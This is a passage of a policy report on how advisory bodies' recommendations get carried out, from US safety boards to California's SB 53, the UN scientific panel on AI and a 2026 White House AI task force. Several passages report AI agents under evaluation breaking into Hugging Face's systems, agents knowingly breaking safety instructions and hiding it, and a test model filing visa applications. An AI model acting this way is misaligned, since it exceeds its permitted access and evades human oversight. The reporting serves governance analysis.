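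How easily a recommendation can be carried out depends heavily on what it asks for. After an anchor struck an oil pipeline off California in 2021, the board asked the pipeline regulator to publish a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt safety management systems. The regulator published it in March 2025. The recommendations that followed the January 2025 collision of an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people, have been harder to carry out. The secretary of transportation acted at once on the urgent ones. The final report a year later made 50 recommendations, including one to require cockpit equipment that receives the positions of nearby aircraft. In simulations, this equipment could have alerted pilots 59 seconds before the collision, according to AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*.

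The Senate and the House each had a bill on the subject but left for their August 2026 recess without agreeing on a final text. By then, six months after the final report, the NTSB said the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the gaps that had contributed to the collision. Congress isn't subject to the 90-day rule. A duty to respond can show the public which official has refused to act, but it helps less when the fix requires a new law.

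The NTSB also has staff who keep pressing recipients to respond. In 2025 its recommendations division reviewed 132 responses, held about 60 meetings with recipients and followed up 138 times by email or phone. When the board closes a recommendation to the Transportation Department or the Coast Guard as unacceptable, it has to summarise the agency's response and its own reasoning for Congress. A temporary commission could ask for the same 90-day reply, but if it closed 60 days after reporting, it would have no staff left to review the reply when it came due.

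### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 to gain public trust in nuclear work after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, according to The Spokesman-Review. The board should have five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) describes it as the only federal agency that independently oversees safety at about 100 defence nuclear facilities. The Department of Energy (DOE) controls these sites and sets many of their safety rules.

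On paper, the rules for answering the DNFSB are tougher than those for the NTSB. After the board publishes a recommendation, the secretary of energy has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part, and to describe what the department will do. The board can extend this by up to 45 days, according to the statute's text as reposted by CustomsMobile. If the secretary rejects the recommendation, the board can reaffirm or revise it. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 2286d* (2016), the secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision and must publish the reasons in the *Federal Register* and send them to six congressional committees.

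Officials also can't legally accept a recommendation and then ignore it. The U.S. Code's *§ 2286d* (2023) requires the secretary to send the board an implementation plan within 90 days for whatever the department has accepted. The department must also report to Congress each year on the state of these plans, as it did in DOE's *Department of Energy Activities Relating to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026).

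The secretary can still reject a recommendation, as the department did with Recommendation 2019-2, on the safety of facilities at Savannah River in South Carolina that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. In October 2023 the board instead used its power to require reports, asking for a yearly report and briefing on how the department was protecting nearby workers from a release of tritium, for instance in a fire after an earthquake. The board did not receive the report due on 4 April 2026.

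By then the board had nearly run out of members. According to the GAO report, it fell to two in January 2025 and lost its quorum, the minimum it needs for formal decisions. Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38* dates the loss to a retirement in February. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reported that Thomas Summers, the acting chairman, left when his term ended on 18 October 2025, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member. GAO had warned the month before that a board of one could lose the ability to issue recommendations or hold hearings. If that happened, the secretary would receive no new recommendations that required an answer.

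Congress had tried to prevent long vacancies. Within 180 days of the end of a member's term, the president must either nominate someone or send a Senate committee the reasons for not doing so and a plan, according to DOE's *DNFSB legislation*. For Summers's seat, that deadline fell in mid-April 2026. In July, Lee was still the board's only member, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*.

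The board also began to lose access to information. DNFSB (2025) reported no denials to Congress for the first half of 2025. DNFSB (2026) again reported no formal denials for the second half, but complained of delays. On 10 July 2026, DNFSB (2026) told Congress that the department had explicitly refused eight requests in six months. Several of these refusals ended access that the board's staff had held for years, including access to regular safety calls among the weapons sites, reports from the Nevada site and schedules for experiments there with nuclear material. The board said it could no longer complete some reviews, including a review of the electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray current at the Pantex plant in Texas.

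In the replies the board quotes, the department mostly makes two arguments. Some of the papers and meetings were "pre-decisional", meaning that officials were still making up their minds, and others concerned facilities outside the board's remit. An agency does need some room to deliberate in private, and the board has no authority over ordinary buildings. But the board answers that the redactions also remove information about the facilities it is supposed to oversee. Outsiders probably can't settle this without reading the redacted passages.

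The department had also stopped answering much of the correspondence. In a letter of 29 April, DNFSB (2026) listed overdue reports, unfulfilled commitments and refused requests, and asked for a plan by 30 May. The secretary had not replied by the time of the July letter. In the same six months, the department met three of the board's reporting requirements but fulfilled none of the overdue or newly due commitments in its implementation plans. Some of these commitments fell under a 2020 recommendation on nuclear safety rules, and the department was now revising those rules. It had formally accepted the recommendation years earlier, when the board had enough members to issue recommendations.

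Vacancies probably made this easier. DNFSB officials had told GAO that the department might take the agency's technical letters less seriously without a full board, and the explicit refusals began about three months after Lee was left alone. The timing doesn't prove the connection, because a memorandum from the department's leadership in March 2026 also told staff to limit what they shared. There had been an earlier dispute, too. In 2021 Congress told the two agencies to write down how access would work, after what the board calls a period of significant problems. By GAO's account, the board did not lose its quorum for the first time until at least two years later, so the department had been able to obstruct it even when it had one. (The board had its own troubles as well. GAO traced much of an earlier decline in its effectiveness to bad relations among its members.)

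The statute requires the board to tell Congress every six months which requests the secretary has denied, and Lee could list them even without a quorum. The press covered her letter, and Neugeboren (2026) was still reporting on the dispute in late November in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*.

### Base closure lists

The military base closure commissions had more power than a duty to respond would have given them, because their lists took effect unless Congress rejected them as a whole. Under a 1990 law that governed four of the five rounds, the secretary of defense proposed closures based on published criteria and a forecast of the forces the country would need. An independent commission held hearings and could change the list. The president could approve the list or send it back once, and Congress then had 45 days to reject it by joint resolution.

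A president who had just approved a list would probably veto such a resolution, so in practice opponents would have needed two-thirds of both chambers. They never came close to that, and in October 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting that year's list. Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to save the Philadelphia naval shipyard, but in 1994 the Supreme Court held that judges could not review the president's approval under that law.

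The arrangement suited a particular political problem. Most legislators agreed the country had too many bases, but each wanted to keep the one at home. An up-or-down vote on the whole list let a member oppose a local closure in public while knowing it would go ahead. The Defense Department owned the bases and had a legal deadline for closing those on the list. The commission also chose from a fixed set of sites, using criteria Congress had already seen.

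Advice on catastrophic risk rarely has these features. Most of the Hart-Rudman Commission's recommendations, for instance, needed new money, new law or both. Congress would have good reason to refuse to let such a package take effect automatically, because that would give a commission open-ended power to make policy. Even a narrow list can contain costly mistakes. The Government Accountability Office later found that the 2005 base-closure round had cost about $35 billion to carry out, against an original estimate of $21 billion. The mechanism might suit one well-defined part of a risk programme, such as choosing which of several old laboratories to close.

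### British public inquiries

Britain uses public inquiries much more after disasters. Under the Inquiries Act 2005, a minister sets up an inquiry, which can compel witnesses to give evidence but can't rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. The inquiry ends when the chair, after delivering the report, notifies the minister that it has fulfilled its terms of reference. The act does not require the government to respond to the recommendations. Ministers usually respond anyway, because an inquiry that has spent years hearing from bereaved families is difficult to ignore, but they choose when and in how much detail.

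A chair can sometimes keep an inquiry open to follow up on its recommendations. Sir Brian Langstaff led the inquiry into how thousands of patients got HIV or hepatitis from contaminated blood. In his main report of May 2024, he recommended that within a year the government either commit to each proposal or explain why not. He kept the inquiry open, took more evidence and published a further report in July 2025 on delays in paying compensation. He could do this because he hadn't yet declared his task complete. This isn't a general solution, since an inquiry costs money while it stays open and the minister can end it early.

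In September 2024 a House of Lords committee chaired by Lord Norton of Louth published *Public inquiries: Enhancing public trust*. It found that governments too often accepted recommendations and then failed to carry them out, partly because nobody was responsible for checking. Its main proposal was a joint committee of both houses of Parliament to monitor what happened after inquiries closed. It chose Parliament because ministers are poor judges of their own delays.

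The government replied in February 2025, agreeing that inquiries needed reform but leaving the decision on the proposed committee to Parliament. Later that month, in its response to the inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, it promised to publish a record of inquiry recommendations since 2024 and its responses to them. It said it would consider making the record a legal requirement. In September 2025 it introduced a bill, often called the Hillsborough Law, that would impose a duty of candour on public officials. The bill mainly concerns what officials tell an inquiry, so it would improve the quality of findings more than their use afterwards.

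A British coroner who thinks that action could prevent further deaths writes to the organisation concerned, which must reply within 56 days. In 2009, a fire killed six people at Lakanal House, a London tower block. The coroner wrote to the government in March 2013 and recommended, among other things, a review of the fire safety guidance for building regulations. The responsible minister replied in May, within the deadline. But no procedure required the department to complete the review or report on its progress, and it was still unfinished in June 2017, when the fire at Grenfell Tower killed 72 people.

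### Victoria's implementation monitor

The Australian state of Victoria gave that job to a separate official. After bushfires killed 173 people there in February 2009, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, made 67 recommendations in its final report of July 2010. One of them asked the state to appoint an independent monitor, or use its auditor-general, to report on the others by the end of July 2012.

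In 2011 the state parliament passed a law creating a Bushfires Royal Commission Implementation Monitor. Neil Comrie, a former head of the state police, held the post. He worked from the government's implementation plan, which assigned actions to departments. He could get information from the agencies, and he reported to parliament on whether they had done what they promised.

Comrie found that agencies had completed much of the plan, but he also questioned one of the royal commission's recommendations. The commission had recommended that the state burn at least 5 percent of its public land each year in planned fires, to reduce the fuel for wildfires. Comrie questioned whether a target measured in area was achievable or sensible, because officials could meet it by burning remote land far from any town. If he had only counted completed actions, he would have pressed the agencies to burn more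 land. The government later replaced the area target with one based on the risk to people and property.

The monitor's role was also temporary. Parliament extended it beyond the original 2012 report, and Comrie published his last annual report in 2014. He had served for about three years, long enough to see most of the plan carried out. A new permanent office, the Inspector-General for Emergency Management, then took over the oversight of emergency services. US commissions have seldom had either the time to see most of their recommendations carried out or a successor to take over.

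### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government tried to copy the NTSB for computer security. In May 2021 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major cyber incidents and recommend improvements. The board began work in February 2022 with members from government and private companies. Unlike the NTSB, the board had members with other jobs, it couldn't issue subpoenas, and nobody had a legal duty to answer its recommendations. It rested on an executive order and the department's general power to create advisory committees, without a law of its own.

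In 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board published a blunt report on how Chinese hackers had got into the email accounts of senior US officials through Microsoft's systems. It concluded that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft publicly accepted responsibility, probably because the criticism was specific and the company sells a lot of software to the government.

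The board then turned to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into several large US telephone companies. This investigation was still in its early stages on 20 January 2025, when the acting secretary of homeland security issued a memorandum ending the membership of all the department's advisory committees, citing the need to avoid misuse of resources and keep the committees focused on national security. The investigation stopped, and the board published no findings. The FBI and other agencies continued their own work on the hackers, but criminal and intelligence investigations have a different purpose, and their results are usually secret. By October 2025 nobody had appointed new members to the board.

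The same memorandum removed the members of the department's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. Biden's executive order on AI had called for the board in October 2023, and the department announced its 22 members in April 2024, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google's parent company and Nvidia. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, on who should be responsible for the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure. Two months later President Trump revoked Biden's order on the same day the members lost their seats. The board had lasted about nine months, less than most temporary commissions.

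Neither board had a fixed end date. The AI commission that Congress created in 2018 did, and it lasted more than three years because a president couldn't abolish it by order.

In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security asked Congress to pass a law making the cyber board permanent and giving it a limited subpoena power. A Senate committee held a hearing on the board in January 2024. Some witnesses wanted full-time members and stricter conflict-of-interest rules before Congress gave the board more power, because employees of security companies were helping to investigate their competitors. Congress had not passed a law by the time the board's members were dismissed.

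The nuclear board, the DNFSB, shows that a statute would have partly helped the Cyber Safety Review Board. The DNFSB's statute didn't stop it from losing four of its five members or make the Energy Department answer. But the agency still had its technical staff, and its last member could report the department's refusals to Congress. When the Cyber Safety Review Board lost its members, no one was left with a legal duty to finish the investigation or explain publicly why it had stopped.

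## The California and United Nations panels on AI

Two temporary panels on AI got results unusually quickly. A group of academics in California reported on 17 June 2025, and 104 days later the governor signed a law that followed much of their advice. A United Nations advisory body proposed an international scientific panel in September 2024, and the General Assembly set one up within a year. In both cases, somebody with the power to act had asked for the advice and was already under pressure to do something about AI.

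### California after the veto of SB 1047

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. It would have required developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors every year, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that its rules depended on a model's size and cost rather than on how people were using it, although a smaller model might be just as dangerous.

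Newsom then asked outside experts for help. Their group was called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, and the Transparency Coalition's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) dates it to late 2024. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group used "frontier models" to mean the most capable general-purpose systems (Inside Global Tech, 2025). It published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments and finished the report in June.

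*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight principles but takes no position on any particular bill. The National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes the approach as "trust but verify". The working group wanted developers to publish more about how they handle risk. Whistleblowers, outside evaluators and accident reports would then help the public check those accounts.

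Unlike the officials who received the Hart-Rudman Commission's plan, Newsom had asked for the panel's advice, and he had blocked the previous bill himself. A governor who asks for advice on what kind of AI law would be reasonable will find it awkward to veto a bill that follows that advice.

### What reached SB 53

Before the working group published its draft, Wiener's next bill, SB 53, contained whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, both taken from SB 1047. He added duties to publish safety information and report incidents in July 2025, after the final report. The Assembly amended these duties into their final form on 5 September and named them the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The Senate agreed to the amended bill by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and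 Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

The table matches the working group's main advice to the law. Section numbers refer to California's Business and Professions Code unless marked otherwise.

| Subject | Working group's advice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Developers should disclose more about safety | § 22757.12: large developers publish a safety framework; all frontier developers publish a report with each new frontier model |
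| Incidents | Create a system for reporting harm after release | § 22757.13: developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Protect people who report risks | Labor Code § 1107 onwards: protects employees whose work concerns critical safety risks |
| Outside evaluation | Encourage it, and shield good-faith evaluators from legal action | § 22757.12: large developers describe how far they used outside evaluators |
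| Thresholds | Fit them to the purpose and keep them up to date | §§ 22757.11 and 22757.14: fixed by computing power and revenue, with a yearly review |

Legislators weakened the working group's proposals on outside evaluation the most. The July version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September. The law also gives independent researchers no legal protection. A large developer must disclose how much it used outside evaluators, but it can comply by saying that it used none. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. This gives the law some means of verification, but the law still relies more on trust than the working group proposed.

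SB 53's threshold is odd, given that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it measured size instead of danger. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a small company with a dangerous model could still escape most of the law. The working group thought computing power was a useful threshold mainly in combination with other measures, and it was wary of general measures of company size.

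Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, says that SB 53 adopts key elements of the report. It does, but many of those elements predate the report. SB 1047 had also required developers to publish a version of their safety plans, report incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Goodwin (2025), another law firm, calls the vetoed bill a "stricter version" of the new one. The working group probably mattered more for settling which parts of Wiener's first bill the governor could accept than for supplying ideas. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as "commonsense guardrails" that would also help innovation, a balance similar to the one the working group had recommended.

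The bill had other influences besides the report. The California Legislature's bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sources.

### The yearly reviews that begin in 2027

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law's text, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), three state offices then have recurring work to do:

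- **The Office of Emergency Services** must report every year from 1 January 2027 on the safety incidents it has reviewed, with the details combined and made anonymous. The report goes to the legislature and the governor.
- **The attorney general** must publish a similar yearly report from the same date on what whistleblowers have disclosed.
- **The Department of Technology** must review technical progress, research and international standards by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It then recommends to the legislature whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

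Large developers must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year and explain any material change within 30 days. None of the state's reports was due by October 2026, so there is no evidence yet on how candid or useful they will be.

The Department of Technology comes closest to being able to correct the working group's conclusions, but it can only recommend new definitions, and the legislature would have to pass another law to adopt them. If computing power turns out to be a poor indicator of danger, for instance because developers learn to train capable models with less of it, the department can report this every January. It is not similarly instructed to assess whether publishing safety frameworks makes anyone safer, which was the working group's main assumption.

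The other two reports could supply evidence on that question. If several companies reported in one year that their models had evaded controls, legislators would have reason to doubt that disclosure was enough. However, combined, anonymous figures may not show which company's framework failed or why. The public can't request the underlying incident reports, because the law exempts them from the state's public records act.

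The working group's draft needed updating within three months. In the final version, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the evidence on AI's contribution to weapons risks and on loss of control had grown since the draft. SB 53 gives the group no role in the yearly reviews, so the three offices will have to notice later changes in the evidence themselves. This is still a better arrangement than Congress made for the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

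### The United Nations advisory body

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI for 12 months from 26 October 2023. According to the United Nations, the body had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. It produced an interim report in less than two months. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, a fund to help poorer countries use AI and a small AI office close to the secretary-general.

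Governments agreed to the panel and the dialogue almost at once. On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology that committed it to creating both. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel "the direct product" of the advisory body's recommendation. But the body's final report had come out only three days before the Assembly adopted the Compact, which diplomats had been negotiating for months, so that report can't have persuaded governments. The advisory body's interim report and its members' talks with governments are more likely to have done so.

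The most expensive recommendation, on AI capacity-building, made less progress. The advisory body estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated equipment and services. In July 2026 Guterres was still promising to set out proposals on capacity "soon" (United Nations, 2026).

### What the General Assembly changed

The Compact left the panel's details open, and governments took another eleven months to settle them. Costa Rica and Spain circulated the first draft in March 2025. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, it proposed a committee of 20 experts, appointed by the secretary-general, to control the panel's work, and an advisory committee of 40 elected by the Assembly. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* reports that by May a single panel of 40, chosen by a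 separate appointment committee, had replaced both. In the end the governments dropped the appointment committee too.

The UN General Assembly adopted the final text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The table compares this resolution with the advisory body's proposal.

| | Advisory body's proposal | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
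| Members | 30 to 50, from governments' nominations and individual applications | 40; the secretary-general recommends them after an open call and the Assembly appoints them |
| Term | Three to five years at first; the secretary-general reviews any extension | Three years for members; the Assembly may decide on continuation at its 82nd session |
| Task | Yearly report, quarterly digests on helpful uses of AI, extra reports on new risks | One yearly report, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", plus briefs as needed; no military AI |
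| Secretariat | Proposed UN AI office, with other UN agencies | Existing UN staff |
| Money | A steering committee to oversee resources | No new budget; voluntary donations, made public |

The membership is close to what the advisory body wanted, though the resolution adds a limit of two people from any one country or employer. It also moves the power to extend the panel from the secretary-general to the Assembly, where governments that dislike the panel's findings can vote. The main retreat from the advisory body's proposal was on money and staff. The advisory body had imagined an office to coordinate the different parts, but the Assembly told the secretary-general to manage "within existing resources".

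The Assembly had agreed on the text, but the United States asked for a recorded vote when the secretary-general's list of members came before it in February 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the United States objected to the panel and that the vote was 117 to 2, with two abstentions. The panel still has two members from the United States, along with two from China. Companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

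The resolution gives the panel no end date, so it is a standing body in a rather weak sense. The members' terms end in February 2029. At the session that begins in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel in its present form. The resolution has no provision for what happens if the Assembly makes no decision. The panel might continue to exist in law but lose all its members on the same day, a worse version of what happened to the US nuclear safety board.

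### The panel's first report and first brief

The UN panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The United Nations (2026) called the report the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. A comprehensive report is due in 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described an "evidence dilemma". Governments need good evidence before they make large decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act towards goals with little supervision) will follow their instructions, and growing evidence of cases where they don't. It also listed questions it couldn't answer with confidence, including whether any existing laws, standards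 and company policies on AI work in practice.

Because of the ban on military subjects, the panel also left out malicious uses of chemical and biological technology that touch on the military domain. It will therefore give governments only a partial account of how AI could change biological weapons.

The panel acknowledged that it could not have done its work without contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, with staff lent by other UN bodies. To protect the panel's independence, the people who help draft its reports answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration. This is sensible, but it doesn't protect the panel from losing a donor. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense also depends on donors, but unlike the panel, it doesn't need to keep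 the goodwill of 193 governments.

In July the panel had named possible subjects for shorter briefs, including the environment, child safety and financial markets. Its first brief, published on 21 September, instead assessed an incident from that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. An ordinary commission would still have been waiting for clearances, and one that had already closed could not have responded.

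According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The most immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel's more serious concern was that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

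The announcement says the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", but the brief does not predict a severe loss of control. It also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable. One incident, however well documented, can show that a failure is possible, but not how common such failures are or whether better security would have stopped this one. The panel separated what had happened from what more capable agents might do, which should make the brief easier to correct when more evidence arrives.

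### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, an older project, does some of the same work without a UN mandate. At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments agreed to support a review of the science on advanced AI. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026.

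The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides the report's secretariat. Countries and international organisations nominate people to an expert advisory panel, but the writing team controls the content. No treaty or UN resolution says who must renew the project's mandate or when. Each edition has appeared shortly before the next summit in the series that began at Bletchley. In practice, the report depends on the British government continuing to host it, other governments continuing to nominate advisers, and somebody holding another summit. This makes it easier to end than the UN panel, since a change in British policy could be enough, without a UN vote.

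The informality also has advantages. The team could start planning the 2026 edition in February 2025, within weeks of publishing the previous one, without negotiating new terms of reference. A year between editions soon proved too long, so the team began issuing shorter "Key Updates". One in October 2025 covered new capabilities and their risks, and another in November covered technical safeguards and risk management. The next full edition could then include the same developments. The team could add these updates without changing a charter, whereas the UN panel can issue briefs only because its resolution provides for them.

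The two projects overlap a good deal. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel cites the 2026 safety report in its preliminary report. The advisory body had hoped for this kind of cooperation and named the British-commissioned report as work that a UN panel should build on. The safety report deals with the risks of general-purpose AI, while the UN panel also has to cover health, farming, jobs, culture and human rights. Sharing a chairman should help prevent duplication, but it also means the two bodies' conclusions on loss of control are less independent than they may look.

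### Whether anyone has to answer

No government or company has a duty to respond to the UN panel or the safety report. The UN resolution comes closest to designating a recipient for the findings. It requires the panel to present its yearly report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and others that lasts up to two days, and allows the panel's co-chairs to brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. At one such briefing, the Assembly's president told delegates that it was the start of "a continuing conversation", according to a UN transcript. The resolution also encourages UN agencies to consider the panel's work when they help countries build AI capacity.

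The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the preliminary report came out. Few governments could have prepared a considered reply in that time. According to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the meeting discussed the findings under four groups of subjects. Guterres had told governments "Do not wait", but he had no power to make them act.

The US transport board's recommendations come with a duty to respond, but a similar duty would not fit either scientific body very well. Both assess evidence and avoid telling governments what to do, so governments would have no recommendations to respond to. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change deals with this by having governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line. This makes it hard for them to dispute the findings afterwards, but the approval is slow and gives each government a chance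 to soften the text. The UN's AI panel publishes on its own responsibility, which let it produce a brief on the Hugging Face incident in weeks but also leaves governments free to ignore it.

On the day the brief appeared, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Guterres noted their call to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The advisory body had discussed an international AI agency in 2024 but did not recommend one. The declaration came too soon to be a response to the brief, though the incident may have made it easier to sign.

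The next chance for something like a collective answer is in May 2027, when the Dialogue meets in New York. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The results feed into the same review of the Global Digital Compact at which the Assembly may decide the panel's future.

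## The Super Intelligence Force and proposals for a congressional commission on AI

President Trump announced a federal task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. Governor Newsom of California had also asked for advice on AI, but he wanted to know what kind of law would be reasonable. Trump had already ruled out federal regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* A month later, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. They take control on 3 January 2027, about six weeks before the force's report is due, and some of them want Congress to set up a body of its own.

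### The founding documents

Trump announced the force in a social media post, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). In the post, he gave the force the job of coordinating federal work on AI and dealing with consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others, but set no timeline and didn't say what authority it would have. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. In Executive Order 14434, signed on 29 September, Trump told agencies to use the term in official papers other than statutes, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

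The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the 120-day deadline for the force's report runs from that adoption, so the report is due on 12 February 2027. If the deadline ran from the announcement, the report would be due on 1 February.

The White House has not released detailed information about the force, so the public knows its charter mainly through the press. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* gives the fullest account. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. The vice chairmen are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David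 Sacks, Trump's previous AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

The charter calls for a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The force will look at finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services, water and biosecurity. It will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to get around their models' safeguards.

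The report goes to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Hindustan Times mentions no duty to publish it, no end date for the force and no official who must act on the findings. The charter may still contain such terms, since reporters tend to write about members and deadlines. If it doesn't, Trump can decide who reads the report. The force could also keep coordinating AI policy after February, or Trump could close it with another post. President Biden's board on AI safety in critical infrastructure was set up under an executive order and lasted about nine months.

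The force has one advantage over most commissions Congress has created. Its leaders run agencies, so they can carry out some of their own proposals, and the president, to whom they report, can give orders to the rest of the executive branch. The Hart-Rudman Commission had no authority over the departments it wanted to reorganise. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment for the attention it would bring to AI, but objected that nobody knew what authority the new role carried or whether it included reviewing the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

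### The first meeting and the Justice Department

At its first meeting the force commissioned a second report, from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The public may find this report easier to obtain than the main one, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act should apply to the science council, which draws on outside experts. The council's report would then go to the Library of Congress, and the president would have to give Congress a response to its public recommendations. The force may be exempt from the act because it is a group of federal officials, although it isn't clear whether Sacks and Rice count as members.

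*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders also divided up the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September. Michael is to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other problems early. The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action", but according to the White House, they did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. California's SB 53, by contrast, already makes reporting critical safety incidents mandatory.

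The administration's answer is that existing law is enough. In September Trump wrote that the government would be "looking for BAD" with the criminal and civil justice system it already had. The Justice Department then set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November (The National Law Review, 2026). The task force coordinates the department's investigations and lawsuits involving AI, keeps its offices from interfering with each other's work, recommends which cases to prioritise and writes guidance on prosecution. It also takes over the work of an AI task force the department created in January 2026 and serves as the department's main contact with Clayton's group.

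When the task force asks, prosecutors must notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges in a case involving AI. The memorandum doesn't seem to require the task force's approval, but The National Law Review expects the extra step to slow investigations down. The memorandum is mostly about misuse by foreign states, criminal groups, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. That leaves a gap for catastrophic risk, because if a model escapes its developer's controls even though everyone involved followed the rules, there may be no crime to prosecute. The task force can advise on new legislation, but only on proposals that promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

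### The White House accord

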